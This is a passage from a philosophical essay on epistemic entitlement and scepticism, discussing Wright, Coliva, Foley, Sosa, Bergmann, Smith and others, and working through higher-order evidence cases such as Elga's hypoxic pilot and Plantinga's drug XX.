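Pritchard can say that many of the cult's doctrines are not hinges. If some members leave after a failed prophecy, their belief evidently responded to evidence, and outsiders can criticise it in the ordinary way. The cult also shares most of its commitments with everybody else, so critics can argue from those. But a member who is unable to doubt the founder appears to have a hinge, and Pritchard cannot call it less rational than Anna's certainty that she has hands. He accepts a similar result for religious faith, which he thinks has commitments of this kind at its core.

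Coliva has a better answer. The members need the same assumptions as everyone else, since they must use their ears to learn what the founder dreamt and their memories to pass it on, but other people don't need to trust the founder. Because people can form beliefs on evidence without that trust, Coliva can exclude it. Enoch and Schechter reach a similar conclusion by asking which projects are rationally required. Neither answer shows that the founder's dreams are false. And if nothing connects rationality in Coliva's sense with truth, a member could reply that she does not care about being rational in that sense.

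### Faith in one's own faculties

Foley thinks philosophers should stop looking for a guarantee that human faculties are reliable. In *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), he argues that every attempt to provide one has relied on those same faculties. An appeal to natural selection, for instance, uses a scientific theory that people accepted because of observation and reasoning. Confidence in one's faculties therefore involves something like a leap of faith. Foley still thinks opinions can be irrational. A person is rational, in his sense, if her opinions would survive her own most searching criticism, by her own deepest standards. She can meet this condition even if a demon deceives her.

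The condition is harder to meet than it may seem. Most people hold some opinions that they would be embarrassed to examine, and Anna might lose her confidence about last summer if she spent an hour reading her diary. But a complete fanatic could meet the condition. If the cult member's deepest standard is agreement with the founder, she will use that standard to scrutinize her opinions too. Foley accepts that she could be rational, and adds that she may still be badly wrong, unreliable and without knowledge. This is consistent, but it gives Anna little help, since she wanted some assurance that her memory was likely to be right.

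Keith Lehrer tries to give a reason for self-trust with a circular argument. In *Self-Trust* (1997), he distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which involves judging it with the aim of reaching truth and avoiding error. His argument begins with the premise that a person is worthy of her own trust in what she accepts. If so, she is reasonable to accept what she does, including the premise itself. Lehrer compares the premise to the keystone of an arch, which supports the other stones and is supported by them.

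A fortune-teller could defend her own trustworthiness with the same circular argument. Lehrer replies that a justification gives knowledge only if it does not depend on an error, and hers would fail if someone corrected her false belief that she is trustworthy. So the argument can make a person reasonable in her own eyes, but whether she knows anything depends on whether she really is trustworthy, which the argument does not establish.

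In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski observes that people want the truth and trust their faculties to find it long before they hear of scepticism. When they reflect and discover that they cannot show without circularity that their faculties are reliable, they can give up that trust, which would put them at odds with nearly everything they do, or knowingly keep it. Zagzebski thinks keeping it is the rational response. On her account, this trust includes a feeling as well as a belief, and it protects people from a doubt that no further evidence could remove.

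Anna should then be conscientious, which means using her faculties as well as she can to reach the truth. In Zagzebski's view, she can test whether she has succeeded only by seeing whether her beliefs survive further conscientious reflection. This is close to Foley's test, but Zagzebski adds the aim of reaching the truth. A cult member who avoids her sceptical brother because he unsettles her may restore harmony among her beliefs, but she is not trying her best to find the truth. The case is harder if she sincerely believes that avoiding him is the best way to find it, because the cult's founder taught her that outsiders cloud the mind. She would then need to question the judgement she uses to decide what to question.

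### Evidence from explanation and agreement

Evidentialists hold that what a person is justified in believing depends on her evidence, and some of them think she has evidence against the sceptic. Vogel's explanatory argument is one example. Suppose Anna has experiences of a wooden cube that will not go through a round hole. If there really is a cube, its shape explains why it gets stuck. If a computer is producing the experiences, nothing in the machine has that shape, so the program needs an additional rule to make the simulated cube behave as if it had. The real cube explains as much without the additional rule, and the same is true of a great many other experiences.

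This argument starts from how things appear, so it does not assume that perception is reliable. If it works, Alston was wrong to think that perception is basic. But Anna still has to rely on her memory to know how things appeared a minute ago, and to assume that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Smith doubts that the argument is a separate answer to the sceptic. If Anna may favour simple explanations without evidence that they tend to be true, that looks like an entitlement. The explanatory argument reduces the number of faculties that Anna has to trust without evidence, perhaps considerably, but some remain.

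Coherentists look for support in agreement instead. C. I. Lewis compared memories to witnesses who are individually unreliable but independently tell the same story. Suppose somebody draws a number from one to ten, and each of two witnesses has a 40 per cent chance of reporting it correctly. A witness who is wrong is equally likely to give any of the other nine numbers. If one witness says "seven", the probability that the number was seven is 40 per cent. If both say it independently, the probability rises to 80 per cent, because two mistaken witnesses would rarely choose the same wrong number.

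Agreement can therefore turn weak support into strong support. But if each witness is right only 10 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing, their agreement leaves the probability at 10 per cent. For this reason, Lewis held that what people seem to remember has some credibility simply because they seem to remember it. A coherentist who accepts this concedes the liberal's main point, at least for memory, while one who rejects it has to explain why agreement among reports that are no better than guesses should count for anything. The witnesses must also be independent, and Anna's faculties may not be, since the same illness or upbringing could affect several of them at once.

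### Sosa's circle and Bergmann's distinction

Ernest Sosa accepts the circularity but argues that it is harmless. A passage that Wright (2011) quotes in *Frictional Coherentism* presents a dilemma in which either nobody can begin to acquire knowledge, as in the problem of the criterion, or knowledge of reliability comes as easily as it does for Roxanne. Sosa finds the second option clearly unacceptable.

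In *Reflective Knowledge* (2009), Sosa responds by distinguishing two levels of knowledge. Anna has animal knowledge that a book is red if her belief is correct because of her competence at recognising colours. She has reflective knowledge if she also understands how she knows it. To reach this level, she can draw on what she has learned about light, eyes and brains, and on the many occasions when sight, touch and memory have confirmed or corrected one another. All of this uses her faculties, but Sosa thinks any complete understanding of one's own knowledge would have to. According to *Easy knowledge* (2005), Cohen's own solution to his problem relies on the same distinction.

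Anna's position is better than Roxanne's, because touch could have contradicted sight. But she could not detect a consistent fault across all her faculties. A community of crystal-gazers might also have an elaborate and coherent theory of how their crystals work. Sosa replies that they lack animal knowledge because crystal-gazing is unreliable, and that coherence cannot make up for this. The circular reasoning he defends therefore has the same limitation as Alston's track-record argument.

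Michael Bergmann's 2004 paper *Epistemic Circularity: Malignant and Benign* argues that relying on a source of belief to support its own reliability is only sometimes a mistake. If someone doubts her memory, or ought to, she cannot settle the matter by relying on it, and the circularity is malignant. If she has no such doubt and ought to have none, it can be benign. Richard Fumerton would forbid such circularity altogether, but Sosa points out that if every argument for the reliability of a basic source is circular, a ban would leave nobody with warrant for believing that any such source is reliable. Bergmann adds that anyone who thinks a source can justify beliefs without prior support for its reliability should accept that circularity can be benign, whether or not they are reliabilists.

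The distinction gives the right result for Anna after the neurologist's diagnosis. Roxanne is a harder case, because her record still seems worthless even though she has never doubted her gauge. Bergmann could say that she ought to have doubted it once she set out to investigate it, or that readers judge her harshly because they are wondering about the gauge themselves. The first reply makes a great deal depend on when someone ought to doubt. The cult member doesn't doubt the founder either, so whether her circle is benign depends on whether she has overlooked a reason to doubt him.

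## Whether unearned trust bears on truth

Anna relies on her memory because she wants to know what happened last summer. If philosophers tell her she is entitled to do so, she may reasonably ask whether this makes her more likely to remember correctly. Burge and Peacocke make a connection with truth part of entitlement, but Wright does not. Someone could meet all his requirements and still have very unreliable faculties, so critics suspect he has shown only that trust is useful.

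### Pascal's wager and the sceptic's question

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because of what they stand to gain. Wright sets out the reasoning in the same form as Crusoe's choice about the fruit:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | Eternal bliss | Oblivion |
| Do not believe | A bad place | Oblivion |

In Pascal's wager, believing in God turns out better if he exists and no worse if he doesn't. But a person who accepts these payoffs has learned nothing about whether God exists.

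Duncan Pritchard made the same complaint about entitlement, in a passage that Wright quotes. Giving up the assumptions behind all inquiry would bring a person's intellectual life to a halt. That is a practical reason to proceed as if they were true, Pritchard says, "but we knew that already". Carrie Jenkins (2007), in *Entitlement and rationality*, agrees and explains why a practical reason doesn't answer the sceptic. Suppose Anna begins to worry that a demon is producing all her experiences. The worry hardly changes what is practical for her, since she has no better plan than to follow her senses and hope for the best. But it makes her wonder whether she has any reason to think that what she sees is real, which is the doubt the sceptic meant to raise.

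Wright replied in 2014 that his critics cannot settle the matter by defining "epistemic" as "supported by evidence". They need to say what is valuable about evidence and why nothing else could provide that value. He agrees that evidence differs from Pascal's kind of reason. Pascal's argument has no force for someone who does not care about eternal bliss, whereas Anna can conclude from a wet pavement that it has rained without wanting anything. But pragmatic reasons can depend on many kinds of goal. If believing in God would relieve poverty and disease, a person would have a reason to believe that was both pragmatic and moral. Wright argues that a reason that depends on the goal of finding the truth is likewise both pragmatic and epistemic.

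Wright then describes a case that this reply does not cover. A demon offers to teach a mathematician powerful new methods of discovery if he can bring himself to believe Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, before anyone has proved it. Accepting would help him find truths, but the belief would still be flawed because he would have to set aside his own standards of evidence. Wright therefore adds the condition that a real entitlement must promote epistemic goals without compromising any legitimate epistemic standard.

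Trusting one's senses without evidence seems to break the standard of accepting nothing without evidence. Wright answers that this standard is incoherent. What Anna sees through the window is evidence about the weather only if she already takes her eyes to be informative, so someone who accepted nothing without evidence could not treat anything as evidence. He compares regretting this to regretting that not everyone can be at the front of a queue. A sceptic might reply that people could meet the standard by giving up inquiry. Wright is inclined to agree, but he doubts that the standard is worth having, just as nobody would want a morality that forbade all action in case it did harm.

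I think this answers the charge that Anna is doing something improper. If every inquiry has to take something on trust, she breaks no sensible rule by doing so. But it does not follow that what she trusts is likely to be true, as Jenkins had already pointed out. Jenkins imagines a goddess who will make all her other thinking go very well if she believes one false claim for which she has no other reason. The belief would still be irrational, just as a person who writes a random word into a crossword because the goddess will then help with the other clues is not solving that clue well. The purpose of an entry is to be the right word in that place, and Jenkins thinks the purpose of accepting a claim is to accept something probably true. Trust that excludes doubt has the same purpose.

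The comparison is imperfect because a solver who refuses the goddess's help still has a crossword to work on, whereas someone who refuses to trust her senses can't investigate the world at all. This makes trust more excusable without making the senses more reliable. Jenkins even doubts that ordinary trust is always the best policy for inquiry. A brain in a vat might receive accurate information about the world outside in a form it could understand only once it realised it was in a vat.

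### Pedersen's extra goals

Pedersen had pointed out that Wright's comparison of trust with lack of trust ignores the false beliefs that trust produces when the faculty is unreliable. In 2020 he proposed a way around this problem. Luca Moretti's *Problems for Wright's entitlement theory* (2021) presents a simplified version. Suppose Anna wants to form many true beliefs by perception and to avoid false ones. She also values having beliefs that fit together, and having beliefs that she can coherently regard as the result of a search for truth. To regard them this way, she must accept the cornerstones behind them. Each goal she achieves counts for one point.

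| | Her senses are reliable | Her senses are unreliable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She trusts them | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| She does not trust them | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If a thinker trusts unreliable senses, she forms many false beliefs, but they may be coherent, and she can still regard them as the result of honest inquiry. If she withholds trust and forms few beliefs, she only avoids error. Trust is therefore the better option whether or not her senses are reliable.

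Moretti objects that many philosophers value coherence only as a means to the truth. On their view, coherence has no value when beliefs are false and adds none when they are true. Anna then scores two points for trusting her senses if they are reliable and none if they are not, while withholding trust scores one either way, so the totals are equal. Trust would have the higher expected score if her senses were more likely than not to be reliable, but that is what the sceptic asked her to show.

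Pedersen's argument works only if coherence is valuable in itself, and perhaps it is. Even so, the argument implies that a deceiving demon's victim has something valuable because her illusion is coherent. It gives her a reason to trust her senses that would be just as good if they were never accurate.

### A method that deliberation needs

Enoch and Schechter appeal to projects that reason requires and that would fail without the method, rather than to the value of trusting it. McPherson and Plunkett think this is still the wrong kind of ground. In their example, Hallie has taken a drug that lets her believe whatever she chooses. A tone-deaf demon threatens to torture every sentient being unless she believes that he sounds exactly like Ray Charles. She has an overwhelming moral reason to believe it but no epistemic justification, because the threat has nothing to do with how he sings. McPherson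 and Plunkett conclude that any explanation of why a source of belief gives basic justification must refer to some positive connection between that source and the truth, such as reliability or a responsible effort to find the truth.

McPherson and Plunkett apply this requirement to the version in Enoch's 2011 book, which concerns what people need in order to deliberate. They imagine Sally, an ordinary person, and Sparky, an AI system with the same sensory evidence, memory and powers of reasoning. Sparky reaches the same moral conclusions as Sally by the same steps, but it cannot deliberate about what to do. Enoch's account implies that Sally has some justification that Sparky lacks for believing in moral facts. McPherson and Plunkett find this very odd, since Sally's and Sparky's evidence and reasoning do not otherwise differ in a way that matters. It would be equally odd if a demon could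 reduce a man's justification by switching off his ability to deliberate without his noticing.

Their last example is Marjorie, who has strong evidence that scientists prevent her decisions from affecting what she does. If they do, deliberating is pointless. Enoch's account therefore seems to give her some justification for believing that her decisions have effects, which she would have to weigh against her evidence. But whether her decisions have effects is an ordinary question about causes, and surely only experience could help her answer it.

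Enoch could reply that deliberating well partly involves finding out what one ought to do, so the project already aims at truth. McPherson and Plunkett answer that a method's connection with truth must also help explain why the method is justified. The 2008 paper is less vulnerable to this objection than the book, because it requires that a thinker could succeed by using the method, and nobody can succeed in understanding the world without some correct explanations. But a method that could lead to the truth may still be unlikely to do so. McPherson and Plunkett also allow that a method may be justified because explanation requires it. Their criticism therefore weakens the defence of moral intuition more than the defence of inference to the best explanation.

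### Leaching

Anna remembers swimming in a lake last July. Her memory is worthless as evidence if the world began this morning, and according to Wright she has only an entitlement to trust that it didn't. The weakness of that assumption might then spread to her belief about the lake, leaving it as no more than trust. Wright raised this difficulty himself and called it leaching. Sebastiano Moruzzi put it in terms of risk. Someone who accepts a claim without evidence risks accepting a falsehood, and anyone who relies on that claim seems to take the same risk.

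Wright first replied that the risk need not carry over from the foundations to the beliefs that rest on them. If ignorance of a foundation always ruled out knowledge of what rests on it, then anyone who knew the latter would also know the foundation, and Anna could come to know that the past is real just by deducing it from her swim. He denied that deduction always passes knowledge and evidence on to the conclusion. So Anna may know that she swam in the lake although she merely trusts that the past is real.

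He did accept that leaching occurs one level up, in what people know about their own knowledge. Anna's only reason to think that memory gives her knowledge of the past is her trust that the past is real. She may therefore know that she swam, but she does not know that she knows it and is only entitled to claim that she does. This is a small loss for most purposes, but it matters more to Wright, who has to maintain that an entitlement is enough for the right to claim knowledge.

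Critics have not accepted that the lower level is safe. Aidan McGlynn (2017), in *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem*, argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Entitlement, Leaching and Counter-Closure* maintains that both Wright and his critics have misdiagnosed the problem, which does not essentially depend on the principle that evidence for a claim is evidence for whatever follows from it. If so, denying that principle will not solve the problem.

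Moretti defines the risk of accepting a claim as the probability that it is false, which makes the worry precise. Take the hypothesis that the world began this morning, complete with Anna and her apparent memories. Suppose she starts by giving it a probability of 20 per cent. If the hypothesis is true, she would definitely have these memories. Suppose that if the past is real, she had a 75 per cent chance of having them. Taking account of her memories then raises the probability of the hypothesis to 25 per cent. If the hypothesis is true, she did not swim last July, so the risk in believing that she did is at least 25 per cent. This is more than the 20 per cent risk she took in trusting that the past was real. As with Cohen's red table, the direction of the change does not depend on the figures chosen.

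This should not alarm Anna if the hypothesis began with a probability of one in a billion. Moretti shows that if accepting the cornerstone is too risky, so is accepting the beliefs that depend on it. Whether accepting the cornerstone is too risky remains open. Wright's view then depends on whether an entitlement can justify a low estimate of the risk, and he does not explain in his definitions how it could. In *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching*, Moretti and Wright (2022) later restated the worry in a probabilistic framework and offered entitlement theorists two ways of responding, so even Moretti does not think the worry refutes the theory.

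### Zebras and disguised mules

The opposite worry is that trust might turn into evidence too easily. A visitor to a zoo sees striped animals in a pen and concludes that they are zebras, which implies that they are not cleverly disguised mules. She seems to have begun by trusting that there was no trick and ended with visual evidence that there was none. Martin Davies called this apparent change alchemy. Cohen's argument about the red table raises a similar problem for liberals.

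Wright originally blocked alchemy in the same way as leaching, by denying that evidence for a claim is always evidence for what follows from it. In a later discussion, he reports an argument from McGlynn that makes this denial hard to maintain. Evidence that the animals are zebras is surely evidence that they are either zebras or not disguised mules, because anything that supports one half of an "or" statement supports the whole. No zebra is a disguised mule, so the longer claim amounts to saying that the animals are not disguised mules. If obviously equivalent claims share their evidence, the visitor has evidence that the animals are not disguised mules.

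Wright chose to admit some alchemy rather than deny that equivalent claims share their evidence. He now says that the visitor gains evidence against the trick but should not become any more confident that there is none. Suppose, using figures he gives for cases of this form, that before looking she is 50 per cent confident that the animals are zebras and 95 per cent confident that they are not disguised mules. When she sees stripes, her confidence that they are zebras can rise a long way, but not above 95 per cent, because what she sees cannot support a conclusion more strongly than she has reason to trust appearances in the first place.

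The visitor initially gave zebras a 50 per cent chance and disguised mules a 5 per cent chance, which left 45 per cent for other animals. If none of those other animals would look like zebras, seeing stripes rules them out and leaves zebras and disguised mules in the ratio of 50 to 5. She should now be about 91 per cent confident that the animals are zebras. Her confidence that they are not disguised mules should also be about 91 per cent, down from 95.

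Wright compares the visitor to a logician who has proved a theorem and then hears that a less able colleague has proved it too. The logician has more evidence but no more reason for confidence. That seems right, but the colleague's report does not make the theorem less likely. The visitor's observation should reduce her confidence in the claim, so it is strange to call it evidence for that claim. Wright has at least made alchemy harmless, since nobody can use it to strengthen her initial trust.

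The visitor can also say where her 95 per cent came from. She knows that zoos seldom deceive their visitors and that painting mules is a lot of trouble. Anna has no comparable information about whether there is a material world. If she is to start out highly confident that there is one, the entitlement has to justify all of that confidence.

### Smith's stronger conception

Smith argues that entitlement cannot support ordinary beliefs unless it is as strong as the warrant people have for those beliefs. He attributes to Wright a weak conception, on which someone is entitled to trust that other minds exist but not to believe it. In a case like Smith's example of the tear-stained friend, Anna sees her brother crying and believes that he is upset. She ought then to be at least as confident that there are other minds, and Smith thinks that anyone so confident already believes in them. On the weak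 conception, therefore, Anna may believe that her brother is upset but is not entitled to believe that other minds exist, even though she cannot consistently avoid believing it.

This objection matters less if trust is really belief, and Wright does not mind calling it belief. Smith has another objection that is harder to answer. If it is likely, given Anna's position, that other minds exist, there seems to be no reason why she shouldn't believe it. If it isn't likely, the sceptic would have won, because it wouldn't be likely that her brother is upset either. His tears do nothing to make the existence of other minds more probable.

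On a moderate conception, Anna may believe in other minds but could never know that they exist. Smith replies that she could discover this by reflection, and would then be justified in thinking, "There are other minds, but I don't know that there are." This sounds as absurd as "It's raining, but I don't know that it is." Learning that one does not know something is usually a reason to stop believing it. For example, if an eminent primatologist told Anna that nobody knows whether bonobos are humans' closest living relatives, she should no longer be sure that they are.

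Smith concludes that if any entitlements answer the sceptic, they must be full-blooded, meaning that they are as good as any justification a person could have earned. On this view, Anna is entitled to believe that there are other minds, and if she is right, and not merely by luck, she knows it. Smith admits that this can seem too good to be true. Because his conclusion is conditional, a reader could take it as a reason to think that no entitlements answer the sceptic.

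The full-blooded conception gives the right answer to the question about likelihood but does not explain it. Nobody has investigated whether other minds exist without assuming that they do, so it is unclear why their existence should count as likely. The conception would also be hard to combine with Pedersen's suggestion that two people may be entitled to trust incompatible set theories. If both people had the same evidence, at most one of the theories could be more likely than not.

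### What entitlement theorists can still claim

Suppose the critics are right that an entitlement does not make the trusted claim more probable. An entitlement theorist can still defend Anna against the charge of carelessness, because anyone who tested her memory would also have to rely on something untested. The theorist can add that if her memory is reliable, most of her beliefs about last summer are true and she may well know them. The sceptic has given her no evidence that her memory is unreliable.

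The theorist could tie entitlement more closely to truth by following Burge and making reliability a condition of it. Anna would then be unable to tell by reflection whether she was entitled to trust her memory. If reliability is not a condition, her entitlement gives her no reason to think that her memory is reliable. If her brother asks how likely she is to have remembered the summer correctly, saying that she is entitled to trust her memory does not answer his question.

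## When evidence of unreliability defeats the entitlement

Anna's brother might go beyond asking how likely she is to have remembered the summer correctly, and tell her that she never swam in a lake last July and has been muddling her dates since the spring. Only then would she have a reason to distrust her memory. Wright's entitlements last only while a person has no sufficient reason to doubt what she trusts, and most other theories make a similar exception. Graf (2025) notes in *The No Defeater Clause* that philosophers who explain justification by evidence and those who explain it by reliable processes both allow that further information can defeat it. It is harder to say how good a reason for doubt has to be, especially when Anna has to weigh it using the faculty in doubt.

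### Three grounds for doubt

The weakest ground for doubting a belief is that it could be mistaken. Anna might be wrong about the lake, as anyone might be about anything they remember. If that possibility were enough to remove an entitlement, nobody would have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes two demands that people sometimes confuse. The first is that Anna give up a belief unless she has good independent reason to trust it. The second is that she give it up if she has good independent reason to think it mistaken. Katia Vavova and David Christensen argue that only the first demand leads to scepticism. The first demand also requires the kind of evidence that entitlement theorists say Anna can do without.

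A statistic about people like oneself is a stronger ground for doubt. Suppose psychologists find that people of Anna's age misdate one holiday memory in five. This is evidence about Anna, but its effect depends on what she had assumed. If she already thought she was right about four times in five, she has learned nothing. If she thought her memory for dates was nearly perfect, she should become less confident, though she can still rely on it to some extent. She may also have evidence that she is more reliable than the average person in the study, for instance if she has often checked her dates against her diary and found them correct.

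A specific sign that something is wrong now, such as the neurologist's diagnosis, is usually more serious, because Anna's past record no longer shows how well she is doing. But no sharp line separates a specific warning from a remote possibility. Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, imagines someone who learns that she has taken a drug that spoils a certain kind of reasoning. The drug might affect everybody, 30 per cent of people, 1 per cent, or one person in ten thousand. In the last case she should reason much as she would have without the warning. Christensen suggests that a person with no evidence about her own reliability would have a default entitlement to trust her thinking, and that weak evidence against her reliability would hardly reduce that entitlement.

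### A pilot who may be short of oxygen

Most of the literature discusses versions of a case that Adam Elga devised. A pilot, Aisha, is flying an unpressurised plane and calculates from her instrument readings that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed.

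Suppose that Aisha gets such calculations right 99 per cent of the time when she is well and 50 per cent of the time when she is hypoxic, and that there is a 40 per cent chance that she is hypoxic. Suppose also that before doing the calculation she thought the fuel was as likely to last as not, and that she is equally prone to mistakes in either direction. Imagine 1,000 pilots in her position, each of whom has concluded that the fuel will last. About 600 of them are well, and 594 of those are right. The other 400 are hypoxic, and 200 of those are right. In total, 794 are right and 206 are wrong. Aisha cannot tell whether she is hypoxic, so she should be about 79 per cent confident that the fuel will last.

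The same calculation shows how the strength of the warning affects the result:

| What Aisha learns | Chance that she is hypoxic | Confidence that the fuel will last |
|---|---|---|
| Hypoxia is possible at any altitude | One in a million | 99% |
| A tenth of pilots at this altitude have it | 10% | 94% |
| Her fingertips are turning blue | 40% | 79% |
| An accurate sensor shows that she has it | Nearly 100% | 50% |

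In the last row her confidence returns to its starting level, because a calculation that is no better than guessing should not change her opinion. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* makes this point about instruments in general. If she had begun 80 per cent confident because she remembered filling the tank, she should return to 80 per cent, not 50, when hypoxia is certain. From the same starting point, with a 40 per cent chance of hypoxia, she should be about 94 per cent confident.

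Aisha's altitude is higher-order evidence, and it differs from the green lamp over Anna's bookshelf. When Anna learns about the lamp, she can still think that she was right to believe her eyes until then. But Aisha has to wonder whether she ever had good grounds for her conclusion. She would have had the same doubt if she had concluded that the fuel would run out. A colleague on the ground with the same readings and plenty of oxygen has no reason to share it.

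### Setting one's own reasoning aside

Aisha might try to dismiss the warning by reasoning that the instruments show that there is enough fuel and she concluded that there was enough, so she got the right answer and the thin air has not affected her. If her calculation was correct, everything in this argument is true. But a pilot who had botched the calculation could argue the same way and be just as reassured.

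Christensen therefore thinks that Aisha must assess her reliability independently of her reasoning about the fuel. She should set aside what the instrument readings imply about the fuel and ask how likely her conclusion is to be true, given that someone in her condition reached it. Her final confidence should reflect the answer. She did this when she imagined 1,000 pilots.

She may still take into account some facts about her calculation. If she knows that hypoxia affects long division but not addition, she may consider that she only had to add. Christensen illustrates this with a doctor, Freny, whose patient may have either of two diseases. From one blood test, Freny correctly rules out the first disease by simple reasoning and the second by complicated statistics. She then learns that somebody has given her a drug that impairs only complicated statistical reasoning. She should remain confident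 that her patient does not have the first disease, but not that he is free of the second, although the same test supports both conclusions. The drug gives her reason to doubt her statistical reasoning, but not the test result.

Andrew Moon argues that people may sometimes use a disputed belief to answer a challenge to it. In a case that Christensen adapts from him, a reliable friend tells Boris that Peggy is at the party and that, if she is there, Quinn is unreliable about her whereabouts. Quinn, whom Boris hardly knows, then says that Peggy is not at the party. Boris seems entitled to ignore Quinn, but his reason depends on the belief that Quinn disputes. Christensen replies that Boris can rely on the fact that a source he knows to be reliable told him Peggy was there and warned him about Quinn, without assuming that Peggy is there. People who form a belief in these circumstances are usually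 right, and an outsider could see this without taking a view on whether Peggy is there.

In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), Roger White compares this way of thinking about oneself to reading a thermometer. He asks whether a person should treat her own opinions as more or less reliable indicators of the facts, as she treats other people's. He states a rule that her confidence in a conclusion should equal the reliability she would have expected of herself beforehand. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc* (2016), adds that a thermometer reading sometimes needs correcting upwards. If a forecaster planning a picnic estimates a 60 per cent chance of rain, and then learns that wishful thinking often distorts her forecasts, she should become more confident that it will rain.

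White sees a difficulty in treating oneself like this, because it seems to imply that Anna can justifiably prefer her own convictions to her brother's only if she already has reason to think she is more likely than he is to be right. White thinks considerations of probability make this less alarming than it sounds. The comparison also has a limit that matters for entitlement, since someone who doubts a thermometer can rely on her judgement instead, but Aisha has to use her judgement to work out how far to trust it.

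### Whether good reasoning keeps its force

Suppose that Aisha is not in fact hypoxic and that the instrument readings guarantee that she has enough fuel. The oxygen in her blood has no effect on how far the plane can fly, so before take-off she would have agreed that such readings mean the fuel will last, whatever happened to her brain in the meantime. It is therefore odd for her to change her mind about the fuel when she learns something about her brain. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that this is a real problem for standard probability theory, which can handle faulty eyesight. Anna could agree in advance that a wall that looks red may not be red if her colour vision is unreliable, but Aisha could not agree that the same readings may mean too little fuel if she is hypoxic.

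Michael Titelbaum thinks that a rational person cannot be mistaken about what rationality requires in her situation. In his words, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality". This suggests that if Aisha reasoned correctly, she should keep her conclusion and go on believing that her evidence supports it. Brian Weatherson instead thinks Aisha should remain confident about the fuel, because the readings support that, but become less confident that she has reasoned well, because her altitude gives her reason to doubt it.

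Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) gives the most detailed argument, in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*. She begins with two rules that both look correct. One is to believe what the evidence establishes, and the other is to give up a belief if there is strong evidence that flawed reasoning produced it. Aisha cannot follow both. Adding an exception to the first rule for people who may be hypoxic leads to an endless series of exceptions, because someone could also have evidence that she has misapplied the rule with its exception, and she would then need another. A single rule that covered every possible situation would avoid this, but nobody could state it or be guided by it. Philosophers could instead rank the rules by importance, but a person might have evidence that she had applied the ranking wrongly.

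Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that higher-order evidence cannot always defeat a belief. A belief may be perfectly rational even when its holder has apparently strong evidence that it is not. She still considers a pilot who ignores a warning of impairment unreasonable, because people who habitually disregard such evidence will often end up with false beliefs, even if this particular belief is fine.

Christensen accepts that the requirements of rationality can conflict, so that Aisha violates one of them whatever she does, but he thinks that becoming less confident is still her best response. Lasonen-Aarnio asks what makes it the best, since that seems to require a ranking of the rules after all. Miriam Schoenfield offers an explanation based on plans. Someone who has to leave the house at half past ten but always leaves later than planned may do best to plan to leave at ten. The best plan to make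 can therefore differ from the plan that would be best if followed perfectly. Believing whatever the readings support would be Aisha's best plan if she could be sure of following it. But hypoxic pilots who adopt that plan often misjudge what the readings support, so she does better to plan on being cautious.

Another problem with Weatherson's view is that Aisha would believe that the fuel will last while thinking that her evidence may well not support this belief. Sophie Horowitz points out that Aisha could then do the same on flight after flight, count each conclusion as correct, and infer that thin air never affects her. This inference is no more convincing than Roxanne's test of her gauge, which used the same method.

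The two sides disagree less about what Aisha should do than about what to call her belief. Hardly anyone thinks she should rely on her calculation to fly a plane full of passengers out over the Pacific. Lasonen-Aarnio is right that the readings still support the same conclusion as before. But entitlement concerns what a person may rely on, and it is hard to see how Aisha could be entitled to rely fully on a calculation that she has good reason to think she may have botched.

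### Doing the calculation again

If hypoxic pilots guess afresh each time, Aisha can recover her trust in her reasoning without anyone's help by repeating the calculation. Getting the same answer twice would then be some evidence that she is well, and her confidence should rise from 79 to about 87 per cent. If she gets the same answer ten times in a row, it should rise above 99.9 per cent, since someone guessing would almost certainly have given a different answer at least once.

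But hypoxia may well cause her to make the same mistake every time. Ten identical answers would then be no better evidence than one, just as Anna could not discover that she saw blue as green by looking at the books again. Aisha would do better to read the figures over the radio to a controller on the ground. If the controller is right 99 per cent of the time and also finds that there is enough fuel, Aisha should be about 99.7 per cent confident that there is. If the controller disagrees, her confidence should fall to about 4 per cent. She can use this help only because she still trusts her ability to read a dial, hear a voice and understand what it says.

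### Plantinga's drug

Alvin Plantinga describes a case in which someone has reason to doubt all her cognitive faculties at once. In *Where the Conflict Really Lies* (2011), he imagines a drug called XX that, within two hours, ruins the cognitive faculties of 95 per cent of the people who take it, so that most of what they then believe is false. Suppose Anna learns that she took XX this morning. She feels normal and her beliefs seem to fit together, but presumably they would seem to even if the drug had affected her. She appears to have lost her warrant for trusting any of her faculties. Plantinga argues that people who believe in both evolution and naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God, are in a similar position, because they have reason to think that evolution would not have given them reliable faculties. Many philosophers reject that argument but still find the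 drug example troubling.

Anna might look for evidence that she belongs to the lucky 5 per cent by doing some arithmetic, ringing her doctor or checking that the kettle is where she left it. All of this would rely on faculties that the drug may have ruined, but so does her reason for doubting them. She believes she took XX because she remembers swallowing it or because someone told her, and she has to reason from the statistics to a conclusion about herself. If she should not trust her faculties, she should not trust these beliefs either, and without them she has no reason for doubt. She can then trust her faculties again, including her memory of taking the drug, which restarts the doubt. David Hume described a similar cycle in the *Treatise*, where reason first supports the sceptic's arguments and then loses its authority because of them.

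Some philosophers conclude that nobody can rationally have a reason to doubt all her faculties at once, since there is no stable way to respond to one. But doubts vary in scope, and a narrow one can raise the same problem. Christensen imagines a drug that impairs both people's reasoning about birthdays and their ability to allow for the drug's effects. Hui, a volunteer who has taken it, has to answer a question about birthdays. She can't simply go with her first impression, since she knows from earlier trials that this often leads to mistakes. But any attempt to correct for the drug uses reasoning that the drug has probably impaired. Christensen admits that he has no idea what she should believe. If Hui can be in this position about birthdays, it seems arbitrary to say that a drug with a wider effect would leave her with no reason for doubt.

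The cycle does not show that Anna is still entitled to trust her faculties. The argument about XX is a poor way to establish that they are unreliable, because if they are, the argument is worthless. But she can lose her warrant for trusting them without establishing that they are unreliable. It is enough that trusting them leads her to a reason for distrusting them. Plantinga therefore thinks that her doubt survives, because whenever she returns to trusting herself, she also recovers her reason not to.

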